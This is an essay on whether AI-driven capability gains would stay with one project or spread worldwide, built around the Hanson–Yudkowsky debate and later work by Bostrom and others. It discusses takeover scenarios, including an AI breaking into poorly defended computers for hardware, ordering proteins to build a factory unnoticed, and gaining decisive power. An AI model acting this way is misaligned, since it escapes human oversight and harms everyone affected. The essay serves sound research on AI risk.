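# Would AI-driven intelligence gains be worldwide or local? Information-sharing barriers and the human-chimpanzee comparison

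## What it means for an intelligence gain to be local or worldwide

AI developers already use their own systems to help build the next ones. If AI does most of that work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and capability might climb very fast. However fast it climbs, the gains could be local or worldwide. They would be local if one developer kept them and moved far ahead of the others, and worldwide if they spread among developers so readily that nobody got far ahead. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took opposite sides on which was more likely.

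Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described two ways the gap between a leader and its followers can develop. He began by asking why the country that knows most doesn't pull further ahead every year, if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. At those rates, a follower closes a twofold gap in roughly fifteen years. National growth rates also depend on many things besides imported knowledge. Yudkowsky left Japan out of the comparison, though it was possibly the most technically advanced country per head, because he thought its monetary policy had probably held its growth down.

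His other case comes from biology. Hominids, the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees. Each improvement to the brain may have made the next one more valuable. But Yudkowsky pointed out that this feedback would not have separated the two lines if genes had kept crossing between them, since chimpanzees would have received each improvement too. Viruses can in principle carry genes between species, but as far as anyone knows, practically none passed between hominids and chimpanzees.

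The leader improves in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the follower can use the improvement. Is the relationship between AI developers like that between Australia and China, or like that between humans and chimpanzees? Developers publish papers, hire each other's staff and sell products that rivals can study, which resembles trade between countries. But they also keep secrets, and a trick that works in one system may be useless in another. Some countries also fail to catch up, and Yudkowsky mentioned that poor countries whose laws keep out foreign capital can stay poor indefinitely.

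If one developer moved far ahead, whoever controlled it could gain power over everyone else, and there might be nobody strong enough to correct a serious mistake in its AI. If many developers advanced together, power would stay divided and a faulty AI would face others of similar strength, so people would probably have more than one chance to notice and correct the fault.

### The basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a series of improvements in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Yudkowsky distinguished this from a general economic speed-up like the one Hanson had modelled. In Hanson's model, computers run copies of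 human minds and output doubles within months, but nothing is smarter than a person.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on the returns on reinvestment, *k*, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, the first unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two units. If *k* is above one, each round is bigger than the last and growth sustains itself.

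Yudkowsky took *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first artificial self-sustaining reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same *k* can therefore lead to very different growth rates, depending on how long each round takes. For AI, a round might mean rewriting some software or waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky used the reactor as a simple starting example and said he was not arguing by analogy.

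All the world's AI projects taken together might have a *k* above one while no single project does, so a value of *k* doesn't show whether the feedback loop runs within one project or across many. (A project is a company, state programme or AI system that develops AI and can keep or share what it learns.) The writer Kaj Sotala, summarising Yudkowsky's reasoning in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), gave an example. If a project produces only 1% of the progress it uses and takes the rest from outside, making its own research 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. A project that produced everything it used would speed up by the full 50%. A project therefore has to do a large part of the relevant work itself to pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

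A local gain is a rise in capability that stays with one project, which moves further ahead of all others. A worldwide gain is one that many projects share, so that no one of them moves far ahead. Spillover is the progress that a follower gets from the leader's work by any route, including papers, hired staff, products and theft. An information-sharing barrier is anything that stops an improvement made in one place from being used in another, such as secrecy, distance or species boundaries. Incompatible design can also be a barrier, since a rival may know exactly what the leader changed but be unable to use it because the change only works inside the leader's own system. Barriers can also work in one direction only, as when a project reads everyone else's papers but publishes none.

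The lead is how far the front project is ahead, measured either as a length of time or as a ratio of capability. When growth is fast, a short lead in time can be a large lead in capability. In an economy growing at 3% a year, being seven days ahead means being about 0.06% larger. If capability doubles every month, a seven-day lead means being about 18% more capable, and if it doubles every day, 128 times as capable. People who call a lead small because it is only a few weeks are assuming that growth is slow.

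### Speed and spread are separate questions

Much of the literature uses the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and most definitions of takeoff concern speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could meet any of these definitions whether one project was ahead of the rest or many were about level.

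The slang term "foom" combines the two questions, since it usually means that a single project outpaces the rest of the world and does so quickly. The table separates them, with "fast" meaning weeks or months and "slow" meaning years or decades.

| | Local | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A project seven days ahead of its nearest rival finds a much better algorithm. It uses the result to find the next, and within weeks it can shut its rivals down or limit what they build. | AI developers sell improvements to one another as soon as they find them. The world economy doubles every month, and the best AI is never much better than the next best. |
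| **Slow** | One country leads in AI and outgrows the others year after year, without a war, until its economy is larger than the rest of the world's put together. | Over several decades AI takes on more and more research and office work. Firms in many countries offer similar systems, and growth picks up gradually everywhere. |

The top left cell is close to what Yudkowsky called an "extremely local takeoff", and the seven-day figure is his. The top right cell is something like Hanson's expectation. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) thought that the next big change in the world's growth rate would bring a doubling time of between a week and a month, and would leave only moderate inequality between those who started it and everyone else. So a person can expect very fast growth without expecting one AI to take over. The two men also disagreed about speed. Hanson had in mind a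 transition of up to several years, and he thought Yudkowsky's few weeks much too fast.

The bottom left cell deserves more attention than it gets. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively towards anyone. That country would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. This lead could develop over many years, and the countries falling behind would be able to see it happening.

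The speed of an intelligence gain can affect how widely it spreads, because rivals have less time to copy a project that is moving quickly. This is a reason to think some combinations of speed and spread are more likely than others. But the two questions are still separate, since copying might speed up too.

A third process, the economy's uptake of what AI can already do, is easy to confuse with both. Sarma and colleagues call the rate of this uptake "diffusion" and distinguish it from the rate at which capability improves. Uptake also differs from spread between projects. A company might sell its AI to customers in every country while no competitor could build anything as good, in which case the gain in capability would be local even though use was worldwide. Or five companies might match one another within weeks while hospitals and banks were still years from using any of their systems.

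### One company, one country, or AIs as against people

In the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, a "local" gain mostly means one confined to a single AI and the small team behind it. Governments are more likely to care whether a gain is confined to one country. If American companies copied each other within weeks and nobody abroad could follow, the gain would be shared among those companies but local to the United States. The industrial revolution was a similarly mixed case. Hanson observed in *Outside View of Singularity* that Britain, where it started, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more substantially relative to outsiders.

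The biggest barrier to sharing intelligence gains is between AIs and people. In a 2008 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky remarked that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with each other than that humans will keep up with AIs. An improvement that every AI can quickly install may be useless to a human brain. Calling a gain worldwide is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the gain reaches humans or only AIs.

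### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson argued his side in June 2008 in posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky. He looked at growth transitions, which are lasting jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. First movers gained from each transition, but apparently by less each time, and he attributed this partly to people getting better at sharing information.

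The main exchange followed in November and December. On 16 November, in a post titled "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, including leaks of information and shared technical standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but said that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title.

The foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky presents the debate as mainly about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly, but Hanson concluded on 7 December 2008 that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He could easily imagine the whole AI sector growing very fast, but found it hard to imagine one project quickly getting vastly ahead of the rest. He suspected the disagreement came down to how much of a mind's power comes from a few overall design choices (architecture) and how much from the many particular things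 it knows (content). According to Sotala's summary, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. Both were thinking of programs that people write by hand or digital copies of human brains, and today's large trained models are neither.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and began with 45 votes to Hanson's 40. By the end, Hanson led by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided than at the start. Hanson didn't make much of the result because he thought contrarians usually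 win such debates.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky still leaned towards a local explosion, mainly because he expected very large returns on reinvestment, but he granted that Hanson's arguments had moved him somewhat. He also thought the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them, for instance if somebody gave a well-intentioned project enough money, computing power and talent to stay ahead of its competitors.

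## The case that one project would pull ahead of everyone else

Yudkowsky illustrated his argument with an example he thought too extreme to be plausible, taken from Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Suppose a simple trick gives whoever finds it a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, within five seconds. To keep up, a rival would have to find the same trick in the same five seconds, which is very unlikely. It wouldn't matter how many projects there were or how freely they had shared their work until then. Yudkowsky concluded that if the returns on reinvestment are high enough, one project wins almost regardless of everything else.

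Over weeks or years, though, rivals would have time to buy the leader's discovery, copy it or find it for themselves. So Yudkowsky also argued that the leader wouldn't want to sell and that rivals with different designs would struggle to use what the leader had learned. He added that a project would keep more of its gains if it needed less from suppliers.

### Why the returns might be very high

People invented farming, science and computers, but they couldn't use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how those neurons work. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much faster than anything in human history.

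He also thought that steady growth was unlikely once an AI's improvements made it better at improving itself, because the returns would have to shrink at just the right rate to keep progress from either petering out or accelerating out of control. Progress could also jump suddenly. In one of the 2008 posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that it needs another fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then breaks into poorly defended computers all over the internet, or legally rents more, and has far more hardware for every later improvement.

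Yudkowsky also set out the opposite case, that the returns might be poor. In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the step before. If an AI's work on its own design followed this pattern, the AI would gain less from each round of work and soon level off.

Hanson objected that real growth has many causes. Dozens of things in an economy speed one another up, but the total nearly always grows at a steady rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. Anyone can write an equation that goes to infinity by picking two of those things and ignoring the rest, including whatever slows them down. Hanson also guessed that, for Yudkowsky's scenario to happen, an AI would have to become more than a hundred billion billion times as capable to go from unimportant to ruling the world. That takes over sixty doublings, while twenty deep insights that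 each doubled its power would multiply it by only about a million.

Yudkowsky answered that he expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. From there it would have to improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million to reach advanced nanotechnology, and it would keep improving after that. If each insight doubles an AI's power, that improvement would take between seven and twenty insights, so Hanson's twenty would be enough. But the two men may have had different quantities in mind, since Hanson meant something like total economic output. Neither had measured what an insight was worth, and Hanson said he hadn't seen a rapid series of powerful ones in his own reading of AI research.

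### Nearly human design and nearly human ability

Yudkowsky's dialogue "Surprised by Brains" (23 November 2008) is about how easily an observer could have missed an earlier jump. Two characters, the Believer and the Skeptic, have watched the rest of the universe but never seen an intelligent creature, and they argue about what the first humans might do. The Skeptic points out that evolution takes millions of years to produce anything complicated, and that a hand axe is far less impressive than a dividing cell. The Believer expects brains to be much faster, but even his boldest forecast is that, a billion years from then, brains might need as little as ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

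The Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees wouldn't trade ideas too, since they share 95% of their genes with humans and so ought to be 95% as good at it. Even if humans were better at everything, the economic principle of comparative advantage implies that both sides could still gain from trade. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it offered in return would be worth. He can only guess why such a small difference between brains should matter so much. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or perhaps chimpanzees lack a single part that a mind needs to do science.

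Yudkowsky wrote both parts of the dialogue knowing what had happened, so it can't show that AI will make a similar jump. It does show that a person reasoning sensibly from past trends could have missed the last jump. Hanson accepted that humans had left chimpanzees behind, but he attributed this to the species boundary, since humans could copy each other's innovations. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from soon reaching the others, and why an AI that had made a discovery wouldn't use it to trade.

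Yudkowsky gave part of his answer in the 2011 debate, where he said that someone who dials 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't reach 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Similarly, 90% of a human design might not give 90% of a scientist. If AI is like this, two projects could have almost identical systems and only one of them would work. A small lead in design would then become a large lead in ability, even if the two projects had been sharing most of their research.

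Hanson agreed that one project could pull ahead through whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. A model that is almost right is useless, but one that works is as capable as the person, and its owner can copy it. If computers were already cheap when a team got the last detail right, that team could run many fast copies at once. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive at that point. He also suspected that chimpanzees lagged behind humans more in social skills than in brain design.

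The similarity of two brains is also weak evidence about engineering difficulty. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the similarity of human brains implies very little about how hard it is to design the step from the least intelligent person to the most intelligent. It is responding to a related claim, that AI will make this step almost instantly because human brains are so alike. Likewise, an engineer who had built something like a chimpanzee might spend years looking for a small change that turns it into something like a human.

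Today's large AI models usually get somewhat worse, rather than useless, when trained with somewhat less computing power. There could still be a threshold further on, such as the point at which an AI can do research without people, but the comparison with chimpanzees alone isn't enough reason to expect one.

### Why the leader might not sell

In the five-second example, a rival might offer a billion dollars for the trick after one second. Yudkowsky argued that the finder would do better to stay quiet for the other four seconds and take over everything. This holds only if the finder can use the discovery very quickly and has different goals from the rival, because a finder who wanted the same things would lose nothing by sharing.

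Most inventors, though, do better by selling an invention than by keeping it to themselves. Yudkowsky's own example was Stephen King, who gains much more from selling a new novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than from keeping it. Hanson made the general point in 2008 that a firm which keeps a product for its own use gives up whatever others would have paid for it. Few discoveries are worth more to one user than to everyone else combined. An AI project that needs billions of dollars for computers also has to earn or raise that money long before it has anything like a five-second trick.

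But a firm can sell a product without selling the method behind it. Yudkowsky observed that software companies already do this when they keep their source code private, and the leading AI companies do it when they sell access to a model but keep its trained parameters private. In 2008 he thought such secrets usually gave a firm only a small advantage, because it still got most of its progress from outside. Secrets would give a much larger advantage to a project that did most of its own research.

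Fear could also stop projects from sharing. Yudkowsky imagined several teams with emulated researchers, each able to publish its improvements. A team that published would have to trust that no other team was holding back a trick that made its own researchers ten times as fast. Hanson thought this way of thinking was itself dangerous. He wrote that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does, and he worried that talk of a winner-take-all race would lead people to start one. In his view, firms that expected each other to seek ordinary profits would sell to each other and become interdependent. So whether a leader sells depends on what it expects its rivals to do as well as on the technology.

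### Why rivals might not be able to use it

Suppose two AIs each see an apple for the first time, form their own concept of it, and build further knowledge on that concept. Yudkowsky argued that they would then think in different languages, even if both had started from exactly the same program. They could match their concepts of the apple and build a shared vocabulary from there, but this would take effort, and much more if the AIs had different designs.

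Yudkowsky thought the AI research of 2008 supported his view. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold ready-made chess understanding that would plug into a new program. It was easier to give the program the games and let it learn from scratch. He likewise expected improvements to an AI's code to stay with that AI, because it could change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI with different code.

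He allowed that AIs built on the same design might learn to trade, and that a general algorithm could be worth selling to any AI clever enough to understand it. But an AI that clever could already do AI research, and he expected the explosion to have started somewhere by then. He also doubted that translation would slow superintelligences for long. His argument therefore needed the barrier to last only until one project pulled ahead.

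Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start in a great variety of forms and then converge. There were once, for example, steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail. Researchers trying out ideas have little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers have more, and those that stick to odd standards tend to become marginal. By 2013 this argument had shifted Yudkowsky's view, as had the faster progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers shared their algorithms.

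Of all Yudkowsky's reasons, incompatible design has held up worst. AI designs have since converged much as Hanson expected, and most leading language models are now variants of the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. The apple example also leaves out the simplest way to pass on what an AI has learned, which is to copy the whole AI. A rival who downloads or steals a trained model doesn't need to translate its concepts, because the copy already contains them.

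### Doing without suppliers

Hanson had opened the debate with the example of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the first computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never came close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky argued that this was because most of what Engelbart depended on came from outside his laboratory. Engelbart bought his chips and electricity, and his team's better software didn't improve either.

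The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which machines build products atom by atom, including more machines like themselves. A group with a molecular factory could find raw materials almost anywhere and make its own solar cells and computers. Yudkowsky argued that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 probably couldn't take over the world with it, because the computer industry relies on a chain of chip factories. He thought they might be able to with a molecular factory and a library of designs.

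A factory like this would also shorten the time between having an idea and using it. When a laboratory reports a battery that is 50% better, usually nothing comes of it because the battery is too expensive or difficult to make. If a country could rebuild all its weapons around the new battery within minutes, the same report might cause a military crisis.

Yudkowsky's largest concession was that he was willing to believe molecular manufacturing alone would give nobody a sudden advantage. A factory might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing, there might never be a day when one had a self-copying factory and the others had nothing. Designing and debugging the products would also still take an enormous amount of work. He worried much more about combining such manufacturing with researchers that ran on computers,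 because one project could then contain both its suppliers and its scientists.

Hanson doubted that production would become local even then. In many industries, a plant's capacity rises with the volume of its equipment, while the cost of that equipment rises with its surface area. Equipment that handles eight times as much therefore costs only about four times as much, which halves the equipment cost per unit. Small plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the balance varies by industry. In the 1970s, for instance, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because calculations were cheaper on big machines. Buyers chose personal computers anyway, to avoid the trouble of sharing.

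Automation needn't make production local. Hanson suggested that each group might automate one stage and ship its output to the next. He granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that small groups that traded were too, and remained far ahead. Yudkowsky countered that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing. That was a fair description of computing in 2008, but today people routinely send their heaviest computing to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

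Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether an AI could build its own industry unnoticed. Yudkowsky pointed out that some laboratories would make proteins from an emailed DNA sequence and send them back within 72 hours, so an AI that could work out how proteins fold might order the parts of its first molecular factory. Hanson thought this assumed extraordinary intelligence, because a week-old AI would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

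One capability that Yudkowsky placed near the end of an intelligence explosion has since arrived without one. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program with no general intelligence, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. The capability spread within months. In 2021, DeepMind published its method, and a group at the University of Washington published a program that was nearly as accurate. Designing a molecular factory is a much harder task, so AlphaFold doesn't refute Yudkowsky. The leading AI projects also still depend on a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, for their most advanced chips.

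### Which premise matters most

The premise of high returns matters most, because a leader that improves fast enough wins even if every other premise is false. Whether AIs can exchange what they have learned is a separate question that depends on how people design them. But refusing to sell a discovery makes sense mainly when the leader can do more by keeping the discovery to itself than it could earn by selling, which requires high returns.

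A project gets the full benefit of its own improvements only if it does most of the relevant work itself. It might be able to do that without molecular manufacturing if it already had the hardware and needed only better software.

The case depends more on secrecy if the explosion is slower. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if the rest of the world noticed after one year, it would have another year in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

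### Bostrom's version and the view today

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument less dependent on any particular technology. To judge when a front-runner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, he compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had begun. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it together, and none would be likely to get a decisive lead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

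Bostrom also asked whether the front-runner would use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world with them. Governments have scruples and fear failure, and they rely on people with interests of their own. An AI made up of many copies with the same goal might have none of these restraints. The weak point in his comparison is the length of the lead, because the historical lead times come from races at human speed. The Soviet Union caught up with help from spies, and followers who could copy a finished AI might catch up faster.

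*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, keeps the high returns but drops most of the rest of the argument. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research and reserves its best models for internal use. Chinese spies steal one of these models and it works in China, so incompatible design doesn't stop a rival from using it. OpenBrain stays months ahead of its Chinese rival, largely because it has more computing power. In one of the two endings, the American government adds to that lead by moving computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain. Governments also allow AIs to direct the building of robots on a large scale, so the new factories aren't secret.

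Yudkowsky has changed his account too. In 2008 he was emphatically not using neural networks, and he expected AI to come from researchers with a few deep insights into how intelligence works. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe modern AIs as grown rather than built, because engineers train them without understanding the result. They still expect an AI to become far more capable than people and overpower them. But their main conclusion no longer depends on one project being far ahead, because they think a superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In 2013 Yudkowsky considered helping a well-intentioned project stay ahead, but he and Soares now want an international agreement to stop every project.

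## The case that gains would spread as they appeared

Hanson expected much of the world to share in an AI-driven speed-up from early on, partly because first movers seem to have gained less from each successive growth transition. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested three reasons for this decline.

Fewer generations now fit into the time it takes the economy to double. Suppose a group discovers a better way of living and keeps it to itself for a tenth of a doubling time. By Hanson's estimates, the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, so the group would have had roughly a thousand generations in which to outbreed its neighbours. The industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years, and a tenth of that is eighteen months, which is less than one generation.

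Another reason is that people have become better at sharing information. Hanson wrote that when lineages can't share information, a new insight mainly affects the future "via insight-holders displacing others". A useful mutation that can't cross into another species spreads only as its carriers leave more descendants and take over food and territory. But a hunter who sees a neighbour's wheat can get some seed and plant it, so wheat-growing can spread without the neighbour's family replacing the hunter's. As people find more ways to share, "the first insight-holders displace others less".

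Hanson's remaining reason is that competitors who depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. If a car maker buys its tyres from another firm, the tyre firm also gains when the car maker wins customers. As trade connects larger regions, a small group has more partners who gain along with it.

The point about generations may not apply to AI. Hanson acknowledged that it depends on how long a generation lasts, and copying a program can take minutes, so thousands of generations could fit into one month. He was more confident in the trends towards more sharing and more interdependence. But a commenter on his post replied that farming and machinery are hard to keep secret because rivals can work out how they are done, while a company can keep its AI's code on its own server.

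How much interdependence protects followers depends on what the AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that an explosion in software alone would most likely start in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also involved improvements in chip technology, countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would share that power. An explosion that needed the whole industrial base would spread power even more widely.

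In his 2013 post *A History Of Foom*, Hanson went further and suggested that better sharing had caused the growth transitions. Seeds and farm animals carried improvements along trade routes without anyone having to copy a skill in detail. Early in the industrial revolution, farmers shared the results of small trials through journals and meetings. If Hanson is right, whatever speeds up growth next may also make sharing easier. One possible example he gave was copying whole emulated minds. However, a company could copy minds freely internally and give none to its rivals.

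Three transitions are also very few to generalise from. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which everybody picks a favourite comparison and sticks to it. Hanson replied that the past was only a weak guide, but that he preferred ideas economists had already tried out on real growth to new ones invented for AI.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 debate by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists assessing a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools and can use some of them to improve others. It plans to spend millions repeating this process and to keep the improvements to itself, apart from perhaps selling a few minor patents. It expects its costs to eventually fall so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.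 He said that toolmakers often use one tool to improve another, but that especially favourable runs of such improvements usually end quickly, and that no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve, and he foresaw much of what later software would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

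In his reply, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools had sped up the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into using the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Writers would still have to think of something to say. A team that got a 50% boost, which led to another 10% and then another 1%, would end up about two thirds more productive, but the rest of the world would have a thousand times as many brains. Yudkowsky thought that a tool that was itself a mind would be different, because improving the tool would improve the mind that came up with the ideas.

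So the two men largely agreed about why Engelbart's team hadn't taken over, but disagreed about whether AI would be like his tools. Yudkowsky's answer works only if the AI can replace most of the outside researchers and engineers its project relies on. UberTool is still a reasonable model for a project whose AI only helps its staff, however good that help is.

### Many small improvements

Hanson doubted UberTool because of how he thought technology improves. As he explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a tractor can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Further improvements to the same part help less and less. Personal computers used to double in power for their price every couple of years, but somebody typing a letter barely noticed. Hanson added that most small gains come from the people who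 build and use a thing, rather than from research laboratories. A project that hides its product therefore loses the improvements its users would have found.

Robin Hanson thought the world economy should grow more smoothly than anything else, because it has the most parts. Between 1950 and 2003, no single technology produced a visible jump in world output. He saw research as similar, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that academic progress, measured by citations, doesn't come in big lumps in any field. But citations are a poor measure of what a discovery lets people do, and Hanson accepted that a few bigger innovations occur.

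Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether intelligence is also made of many parts. In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared it to whatever makes New York a good city, which consists of thousands of little things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. He pointed out that there aren't twenty species on Earth that each excel at a different aspect of intelligence. Hanson later told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence was having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, a project would have to improve many separate things to get better at everything.

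Many small discoveries also tend to leave competitors closer together than one big discovery does. Suppose two equally good teams look for a hundred improvements of equal value, and each improvement goes to whichever team happens to find it first. The final split will typically be perhaps 55 to 45. If there is only one improvement to find, the team that finds it first gets the entire gain.

But small improvements don't necessarily spread easily. In 2011 an audience member suggested that a single key idea might leak more readily than a vast body of linked knowledge. Hanson answered that the outcome depends on the balance between teams at any moment. Each team may know thirty things that its rivals don't, so insights will leak in both directions. His argument holds when the teams are fairly evenly matched, but in advanced chipmaking, where progress also consists of thousands of small refinements,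 competitors have struggled for years to catch up with the leading manufacturer in Taiwan.

### Architecture and content

Hanson expected an AI's content to matter more than its architecture, the few overall choices in its design. Content includes skills and habits of attention as well as facts, and developers can add it piece by piece. He imagined a large community of developers who had paying customers and shared an architecture and a growing stock of content. It would then be hard for any one project to get far ahead.

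To win through architecture, one project would need a series of powerful insights, each making the AI just good enough to find the next. Even twenty insights that each doubled the AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), which Hanson considered far too small for a takeover.

A millionfold advantage over rivals also requires that none of the twenty insights reach them. If rivals are always one insight behind, the leader is never more than twice as effective, and if they are always five behind, it is never more than 32 times as effective. Hanson argued in 2011 that although computers are faster than brains and programs can rewrite themselves, these advantages don't help one AI project beat another, because every AI project has them.

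His evidence that powerful insights are rare came largely from AI research. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run existing methods on a larger scale. Douglas Lenat also impressed him. Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could improve some of its own rules, and concluded from it that AIs learned slowly because they knew too little. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database, mostly by hand, until the program knew enough to learn by reading.

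Cyc turned out to be a poor bet. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an article comparing the two men's predictions, lists it as a point on which they disagreed. By 2023 Cyc's owner claimed it held 25 million statements, but the AI systems that had learned to use language well weren't built on it. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Today's language models are much closer to that approach than to Cyc, since they have a fairly simple design and learn from enormous quantities of text.

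Yet Hanson also told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI developers would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Training on text does this, though Hanson expected people to do more of the work by hand. Much of the text is publicly available, so one project's use of it doesn't stop another from learning the same things. The transformer shows that a single change of architecture can matter a great deal, but its inventors published it, so a powerful insight doesn't necessarily stay with one project.

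### Standards, leaks and deals

Several factors on Hanson's November 2008 list concern information. Leaks reduce a winner's margin because competitors copy whatever works best. Leaks help competitors more when they share standards, since a firm that learns how a rival improved its engine can do the same if its own has similar parts. Legal barriers can increase the margin by stopping firms from sharing designs or supplies. A patent, for instance, publishes an invention but lets its owner forbid others to use it.

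Firms can also make deals to share the winnings. If they own large stakes in each other, each has less to lose when another wins and less reason to hide what it knows. Hanson illustrated this with the board game *Imperial*, whose players are bankers in Europe during the First World War. A player whose country is under threat can fight or buy control of the country threatening it. Such deals would spread the benefits, though they might let one firm get further ahead technically because the others would mind less.

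Hanson expected AI designs to converge on common standards, as car designs had. A developer who departs from a common standard loses the use of other people's work. Someone who invents a new programming language, for example, has to rewrite nearly all the code that thousands of people have already written and tested in a popular one.

Suppose a hundred equal AI projects each find one improvement a month. A project that shares with the others gets a hundred a month, while one whose design is incompatible with theirs gets only its own and would have to be a hundred times as productive to keep up.

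Yudkowsky also raised the possibility in 2008 that a project could keep its design compatible and read everything the others publish while publishing nothing itself. He thought that nobody wins outright if technology advances smoothly, and that sharing can prevent an outright win if the advances are somewhat steeper. But if progress comes in sudden large jumps, one participant may be able to leave the sharing arrangement, keep reading what the others publish and build up private advantages until it can take over. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second category and AI in the third.

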